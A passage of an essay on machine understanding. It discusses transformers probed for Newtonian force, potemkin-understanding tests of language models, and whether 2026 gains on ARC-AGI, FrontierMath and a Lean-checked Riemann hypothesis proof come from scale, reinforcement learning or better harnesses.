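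Testing a network by fine-tuning it can also overstate what it had already learned. One network predicted a simulated supernova badly, but after fine-tuning it estimated the explosion's energy fairly well. It probably learned to do so during the fine-tuning.

This is a serious objection to reading the nonsensical formulas as a record of what the transformer learned from orbits, but it is less damaging to the probe's original purpose. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network applies Newton's mechanics to a new problem, and people often adapt models to new problems by fine-tuning. If fine-tuning destroys the physics, the physics was of little use to them. As with the board inside Othello-GPT, being able to read a quantity from a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

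### What it took to get a force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer had not learned the law and what would help it do so. They added three inductive biases, one after another.

The first is *spatial smoothness*. When a program sorts coordinates into 7,000 bins, each bin gets its own random starting representation, so neighbouring bins start out unrelated. The transformer has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the original transformer had learned this only roughly. When they tried to read each coordinate from the representations of the bins, the match had an *R*² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The network can hardly calculate an inverse-square force without locating the planet precisely.

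In smaller experiments with simple waves, the shortfall from a perfect map followed a rule:

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Here *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the number of training tokens. Ten times as many bins make the shortfall about 21 times larger, while ten times as much data makes it only about 14 times smaller. The gains from more data also slowed at larger scales. Possible remedies are to use fewer bins or to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

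Ordinary numbers cause a different problem, which the second bias, *stability*, is meant to solve. A network that predicts a whole orbit feeds each prediction back in as input, so small errors add up, and the predicted path may end in the sun or fly off to infinity. The researchers added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks using ordinary numbers beat those using bins at every size of training set. The original researchers had also tried ordinary numbers and found them worse, perhaps because they added no noise.

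These two changes improved the predictions but did not produce a precise force. The network now predicted orbits as Kepler did, apparently by fitting a curve to the past positions and continuing along it. The researchers could read the length and width of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal activity (*R*² of about 0.998).

The third bias, *temporal locality*, made the difference. The researchers let the network see only the two most recent positions instead of a hundred. In Newton's mechanics, two positions close together in time are enough if the strength of the star's pull is known:

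next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position − *GM*Δ*t*² × (current position)/*r*³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term is the pull of the star, whose mass is *M*, over a time step Δ*t*. Suppose *GM* is 1, the time step is 0.2 and the planet moves in a circle of radius 1. It is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves it 0.040 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

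A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to the orbit, so it has to compute something like the force. The researchers could now read the force from its activity with an *R*² of about 0.999, compared with 0.9 for the network given a hundred positions. The ellipse became harder to read, with its *R*² falling to about 0.9.

Part of this result is unsurprising. The pull is the difference between the correct next position and the straight-line one, so any network that predicts accurately from two positions has already nearly calculated the pull's direction and size. But the researchers also found the strength of the force by itself, which no simple sum of positions gives. They used only linear probes, so they didn't show that the network would apply the force to a new problem, the test the original transformer had failed.

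The network that saw a hundred positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one that represented the force precisely. Fitting an ellipse to many points averages out small errors, while step-by-step calculation lets them grow. Someone choosing between the two networks by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that fit ellipses, as Kepler did.

### Supplied structure or learned law

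A Kantian will say that the data alone did not produce the law, however many orbits the transformer was trained on. People first had to supply an ordered space and the principle that what happens next depends on what has just happened, and these sound like Kant's space, time and causality. They also supplied some physics. Liu and colleagues chose the limit of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equation, and a single position would have left out the planet's velocity. Engineers studying an unknown phenomenon wouldn't know which limit to choose, and if they went by accuracy they would choose a long one.

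An empiricist can answer that none of the three biases includes attraction, mass or an inverse square. If the simulated planets had obeyed some other force that depends on position, the same settings would presumably have led the network to that force. Adding noise has nothing to do with Kant, and smoothness only restored an order that the coordinates had before they were divided into bins, which the original transformer had partly recovered from data. These are the weak, general biases that Sutton recommends. They are much weaker than those in a 2023 experiment that Vafa and colleagues mention, in which Pablo Lemos and others recovered the law of gravitation by building Newton's laws of motion into a network.

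The empiricist has the stronger case, with one reservation. The content of the law came from the data, and limiting a network's memory does not give it a concept of cause. But the experiment refutes the simplest argument from prediction, that a network will arrive at the underlying law if its error gets low enough. In this case, the error was lower when the network learned the ellipse. The network also did not acquire a law in Kant's sense, since a force that fits every simulated orbit so far is only a rule without known exceptions.

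### Potemkin understanding

Language models can usually state the rule, so Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether models can apply the concepts they define. They call a set of questions a *keystone* if anyone who misunderstood the concept in a way humans do would get at least one wrong. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it incorrectly, so they treat a correct definition as a keystone. A *potemkin*, named after the sham villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great, is a question that a model gets wrong despite answering the keystone correctly.

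"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met given constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

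The *potemkin rate* is the proportion of wrong answers a model gives to questions about concepts it has defined correctly. For yes-or-no questions the researchers double it, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Actual share of wrong answers | Lowest and highest rates by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47 to 0.66 |
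| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 to 0.52 |

Mancoridis and colleagues report an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete a short poem in which the third line had to rhyme with "out", and it filled in "soft". When they asked whether the two words rhyme, it answered that they do not.

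### How people compare

The researchers say that no human would give this combination of answers. That may be true of the rhyme, but people often state rules that they misapply. In the early 1990s the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur found that many of his students could recite Newton's third law, by which two colliding bodies push on each other equally hard. They still thought a heavy truck pushes harder on a small car than the car pushes on the truck. So for this law, at least, stating the rule correctly does not guarantee understanding, even in people.

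*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection. Students memorise definitions to pass exams, and the researchers never gave their tasks to people, so nobody knows what the human potemkin rate would be. The post also argues that doubling the scores makes the models look worse. That criticism is fair for the yes-or-no questions, but the post also halves the other two rates, which the researchers hadn't doubled. Even with the halved figures, the post's author doubts that people would do as badly.

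Mancoridis and colleagues tried to address the worry about definitions by adding several correct uses of the concept to the keystone, but this improved the results only modestly. However, their standard was strict. A model then had to answer ten more questions correctly, which someone who is right 95% of the time would do only 60% of the time.

Some of the tasks also test more than the concept. In game theory, a model might have to write a payoff table with a particular equilibrium and no repeated numbers. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every such task for the concepts they had defined correctly. Because there was only one task for each of the nine concepts, it is hard to tell whether the models misunderstood equilibria or just couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

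Some models contradicted themselves, which is better evidence that they fail in an unhuman way. Mazur's students were wrong in a consistent way, and would presumably have given the same answer about a bus and a bicycle. The researchers asked each model to produce examples and counterexamples of a concept, and later asked it whether each one was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. A model that writes out intermediate steps can try a rhyme and reject it, so GPT-4o may have made its mistake more because it didn't check its answer than because it lacked the concept.

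Reasoning did not help in another test. After a model had answered an exam question correctly, it wrote and answered related questions, then graded the answers, some of which contained deliberate errors. The potemkin rate was 0.66 for o3-mini, a reasoning model, and 0.46 for GPT-4o. The researchers call these figures lower bounds, since a model can also fail to notice its own mistakes. But the test counts every slip as a misunderstanding. In one case, Claude correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if the father's grandfather of one and the mother's grandfather of the other were brothers, then marked the answer wrong. Many people who know what a cousin is would have to draw a family tree to check this.

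These models are all several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the potemkin tests or the orbit prompts on the leading models of 2026 and published the results. The nearest recent evidence comes from testing whether models can use what a person knows to predict how that person will act. In a typical story from a test called SimpleToM, a shopper picks up a closed tin of crisps that have gone mouldy. Models usually recognise that she doesn't know about the mould, but many then predict that she will complain instead of paying. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found that the models it tested did between 21 and 72 percentage points worse on such applied questions than on the direct question about knowledge. Help with reasoning closed part of the gap, so at least some of it comes from models failing to use an ability they have. But the models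 tested included a Llama model and OpenAI's small GPT-oss-20B from 2025, so the result doesn't show whether the gap persists in the leading models of 2026.

### A test that could count against either side

Researchers could repeat the orbit experiments in a way that would produce evidence against one side or the other. They could simulate planets under an invented force that falls to an eighth of its strength at four times the distance, instead of Newton's sixteenth. No textbook describes such orbits, and they aren't closed ellipses, so neither memory nor Kepler's method would be much use. A current general model would receive the positions in its prompt, which avoids the damage that fine-tuning can do. Once it predicted the orbits accurately, the researchers would ask about a planet that starts at rest, which no planet in the data does. We can calculate from the force how such a planet would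 fall towards the star.

If the model predicted the orbits almost perfectly but got the falling planet wrong, while a simple program that estimated the force from the same positions got it right, people who treat accurate prediction as evidence that a model has grasped the rule should accept that it wasn't evidence in this case. If the model got the fall right for one star after another, without anyone limiting its memory or telling it that forces were involved, the sceptics should accept that prediction had led to a law, and the Kantians should accept that nobody had to supply that law's structure specially.

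The potemkin tests need a human comparison. People and a current model would define the same 32 concepts, and those who defined a concept correctly would then use it, with time to check their work. If the model failed far more often than the people did, and kept contradicting its own answers, its correct definitions would be weak evidence that it understood the concepts. If it failed no more often than they did, and in similar ways, anyone who called its understanding a façade would also have to call the people's understanding one.

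## Have recent gains come from scale alone?

The models in the orbit and potemkin experiments are now several generations old, and newer ones have become much better at tasks that sceptics expected them to fail. People who think capability brings understanding often attribute these gains to scale, meaning larger models, more training data and more computation. If they are right, further scaling should bring further gains, but if the gains had other causes, the smooth fall of loss with computation is a poorer guide to future progress.

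### What has grown

Developers have made models larger and trained them on more text, but they have also done far more reinforcement learning, and reasoning models use more computation for each answer. Engineers have also improved the software around the model, or *harness*. The harness passes the model its inputs, carries out its actions, gives it tools such as a code interpreter, and determines what it can remember.

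In September 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year. GPT-5 still did better on most tests. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI shifting its effort to reinforcement learning, where extra computation improved models more at the time than it did in pretraining. OpenAI has not published the figures, but if the estimate is right, capability rose in this case while total training computation fell. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more computation again.

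Outsiders can't divide up the credit for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model of September 2026, in the same way. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has since released one helpful measure, the perplexity of its base models over time. A perplexity of 8 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Base models have not yet had reinforcement learning, so falling perplexity would show that pretraining is still improving, but not how much this improvement adds to a mathematics score.

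### From coloured squares to games

The ARC-AGI tests are useful for finding the source of the gains because the AI researcher François Chollet designed them to measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar. In the first two versions, each puzzle includes a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

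In a made-up puzzle of this kind, the first grid has three grey columns 2, 5 and 3 squares high, and in its partner the column of 5 is red. In the second pair, the heights are 4, 1 and 3, and the column of 4 turns red. The new grid has columns of 3, 2, 6 and 5. Most people would make only the column of 6 red, because the tallest column turned red both times. But "make every column taller than 3 red" also fits both pairs, and it would turn the column of 5 red too. This is Goodman's riddle on a small scale, and a solver can succeed only if it prefers roughly the same rules as the people who design the puzzles.

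*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each task in the second version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, and at least two of them solved it. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By December, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its own model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 95.0%.

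ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. In one, tu93, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players have to explore, work out how things behave, guess the goal and plan a route to it. The score also compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people needed, which penalises blind trial and error. The average person would therefore score well below 100%, although people can solve all the games. According to OpenAI, the average human tester scores 48% on the public games.

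The best model scored 0.50% in March. Six months later Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

### The same model with a better memory

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both figures. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to decide what to write in its notes and carry forward, like a person with severe amnesia using a notebook to play an unfamiliar game. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of a conversation that gets too long (compaction).

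The foundation tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model's weights were the same throughout, so neither its size nor its training can explain the gap between the columns. Additional computation during play cannot explain it either, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. The effort setting made a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter, so much of the extra thinking may have gone into repeating earlier reasoning. It is less clear which part of the adapter helps most. With effort set to "none" there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more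 than 60 points.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

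But Sol's result also shows that the software doesn't account for all of the gain. Even with a good memory, Sol scored 38.3%, while Astra with similar help scored nearly 100%. Under the official harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The first comparison uses two different sets of games, but a gap of about 60 points is too large for that to explain. The model itself had improved greatly in a few months, and OpenAI has not said how much of the improvement came from scale.

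Whether the adapter's score is fairer depends on what we want to know. In its favor, OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and nobody tests people by erasing their memory after each move. ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness supplies all the information a player needs, and that a future system as general as a person should succeed with it. Chen and colleagues wanted people to settle first which system they are judging, and the 99.9% is the score of Astra together with OpenAI's software.

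Later results show the same gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. The best Standard score by December was 81.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so models are also improving without an adapter.

### What small systems can do

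Some small systems do better on these tests than they should if scale were the whole explanation. The foundation runs an annual contest that strictly limits how much computation entries can use. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and according to Faisal, anyone can run the winning programs offline. These programs may still build on open models that others trained at great expense. A better example is a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is close to Opus 4.5's score on ARC-AGI-2 a year earlier, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 2,300 times as many parameters as this small model.

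*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a self-published paper by Case and Danger, describes a system that uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, much as the Apperception Engine searched for short theories. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. That score is far below 95% but above o3's 3.0%. Combining the system with the neural system that won in 2025 gave 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

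Search also helps large models. The company Poetiq built a system in which GPT-5.2 writes a program for each puzzle, and the system runs it, checks the result and corrects mistakes. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* recounts one critic's objection that a method built for ARC puzzles might not transfer to practical work. The objection also applies to the small systems, because a specialised solver can do well on these puzzles without being able to do much else. Astra, by contrast, also writes software and proves theorems. Scale may matter more for that breadth than for any single test.

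### Mathematics and proofs that nobody can read

Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. A review later found errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers, and in June 2026 Epoch released a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but removing seven problems that every model had failed would have raised the first score to about 7% at most. Correcting wrong answers might have raised it a little more.

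Success on set problems doesn't show that a model can find new results. In October OpenAI published 377 mathematical results at once, all produced by an unreleased model, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. One result was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

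On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis, which is that the interesting zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Alpöge started from an analogous result that Sergei Stepanov proved in 1969 in an easier setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced it with a chain of transformations and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

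He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks such code against the axioms of logic. The kernel has been written in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). The day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and its main library said they had "full confidence" in the proof. They had also confirmed that its final line states the real Riemann hypothesis and not an easier claim, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

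This result is hard to explain as memorisation, since there was no known proof to memorise. It also fits Kant's distinction between two kinds of universality well. In 2004 Xavier Gourdon checked by computer that the first ten trillion zeros lie on the line, which gave the hypothesis only comparative universality, whereas a proof covers every zero. The proof contradicts neither Hume nor Kant, because both thought that we establish mathematical truths by reasoning and not by collecting cases. But it does show that a system that learned from finitely many examples can help to find such reasoning.

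Success at writing proofs in Lean is limited evidence about scale alone, because Lean can check whether an attempted proof works. That suits reinforcement learning and lets a model try repeatedly while answering. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* credits reinforcement learning with automatic checks for much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. In most fields, including medicine and history, no program can check an answer so reliably, so gains may come more slowly there.

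Mathematicians are generally less interested in who finds a proof than in what it teaches them. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* recalls that a group of them told a reporter at a 2024 workshop that a computer was welcome to solve their favourite problem, because they just wanted to read the proof. They can't yet read this one. In WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, the mathematician Abhishek Saha says that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it, and that understanding it could lead to new conjectures and even new fields. The writer Ananyo Bhattacharya describes a good proof as a compact explanation that shows which ideas matter. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert on the parts Claude worked out.

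The proof may get much shorter. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first put the written version at more than 250,000 pages, then said the figure was a joke and that most of the material was probably unnecessary. Superinteressante reports that OpenAI's proof of the weaker version was 49 pages long, and that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could give the argument in half a page. If understanding is compression, as Wilkenfeld holds, Radziwiłł's version shows more understanding than the original.

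Still, a long, clumsy proof doesn't show that the model understood nothing, since it could have had a good idea and written it up badly. It would be more informative to ask Claude which steps would fail if an assumption changed, or why Stepanov's technique needed replacing, because a person who understood the proof could answer these questions. Lean's kernel certifies millions of lines without a mistake but couldn't answer any of them, and I don't know of anyone who thinks it understands the Riemann hypothesis.

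### One continuing trend, or something missing

Defenders of scale have a reasonable answer to the evidence about reinforcement learning and harnesses. Practising on problems and reasoning at length both use computation, so defenders can see both as new ways of following Sutton's advice. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

This answer makes the claim broader but less informative. If "scale" covers computation spent in any way, the claim no longer predicts which ways will work, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 suggests that how computation is spent matters a great deal. The adapter also fits the claim badly, because it raised Astra's score while using fewer tokens. I think the evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that more computation has been necessary for the broadest gains but people also had to find better uses for it.

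Several well-known researchers expect systems built around language models to fall short, however well the models are used. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants systems that learn by predicting what will happen in the world in outline, rather than every pixel or word. A system watching a tree in the wind, for instance, wouldn't need to predict how each leaf moves. Meta's V-JEPA 2 works this way and has helped a robot move unfamiliar objects. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, and computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, have each raised over a billion dollars.

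The best argument from advocates of world models is that a network can predict accurately despite having a bad model of the world. Transformer mentions one that gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York, though the map that researchers reconstructed from it contained impossible streets. But Othello-GPT formed a usable representation of the board from lists of moves, so text prediction doesn't always fail in this way. World models also need scale. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, and they will need far more data to improve as language models did.

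David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, thinks the weakness lies in imitating people. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build systems that learn only from their own experience, as AlphaZero did when it mastered chess without seeing any human games. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and it isn't obvious what would take their place for a system learning to run a hospital.

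Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs compares a language model to a net that has small holes however densely it is woven. He thinks such a model can recombine what it has stored but can't invent a truly new concept, and he wants to join it to a *symbolic* system, which handles explicit concepts and rules, to form what is called a neurosymbolic system. The company's showpiece was a strong, light and flexible sheet based on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's reporter and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced something similar, so the example doesn't show that the symbolic system was needed.

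Cao's general idea has held up better than his example. Lean is a symbolic system, and so is the Python code that Astra wrote when ARC Prize let it use a code interpreter. For tu93, it wrote one program to solve the maze, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked their predictions against what happened. A neurosymbolic researcher can say that symbols are essential here, and a defender of scale can reply that nobody had to build them in, because the network wrote them itself. Both seem right to me, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about who should design the symbolic part.

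Even companies that rely on scale are unsure it will be enough. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, estimates a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

### Which predictions failed, and what the scores leave open

Language models, with help from reinforcement learning and better software, can now solve the ARC puzzles, which many people had long thought memorising systems could hardly solve. The ARC Prize foundation released three preview games in July 2025, and its report on the results a month later, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), still carried the motto "New ideas still needed." The foundation also expected that an AI able to solve the games might still need many more actions than people. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says its prediction still holds for brute-force methods, but that leading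 models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game behaves.

These results also weaken the complaint that machines always need vastly more experience than people. A learner driver in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised practice, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. But in the ARC games, Astra needed less practice than people did. That comparison leaves out everything Astra learned in training, but it also leaves out the years people spend learning about objects, mazes and games.

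It is still unclear whether LeCun is right that scaling language models alone will not produce human-level AI, partly because developers have never relied on scaling alone. Noam Brown of OpenAI says that Astra isn't building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. The ARC games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real problems lack. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027 that is meant to require new ideas. Assuming that models will pass it because they passed the third would be Dreyfus's first step fallacy.

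If understanding is an ability, Astra understands these games at least as well as most people do. If understanding requires an inner model that guides behavior, the score isn't enough, but Astra's notes are interesting evidence. Under the Standard harness, it recorded the state of each game in its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2" for moving a mechanism. Researchers could change a rule in those notes and see whether Astra then played by the false rule, much as they changed discs on Othello-GPT's inner board. This would be harder with the adapter run, which scored higher, because the reasoning the adapter preserves is hidden from outside researchers.
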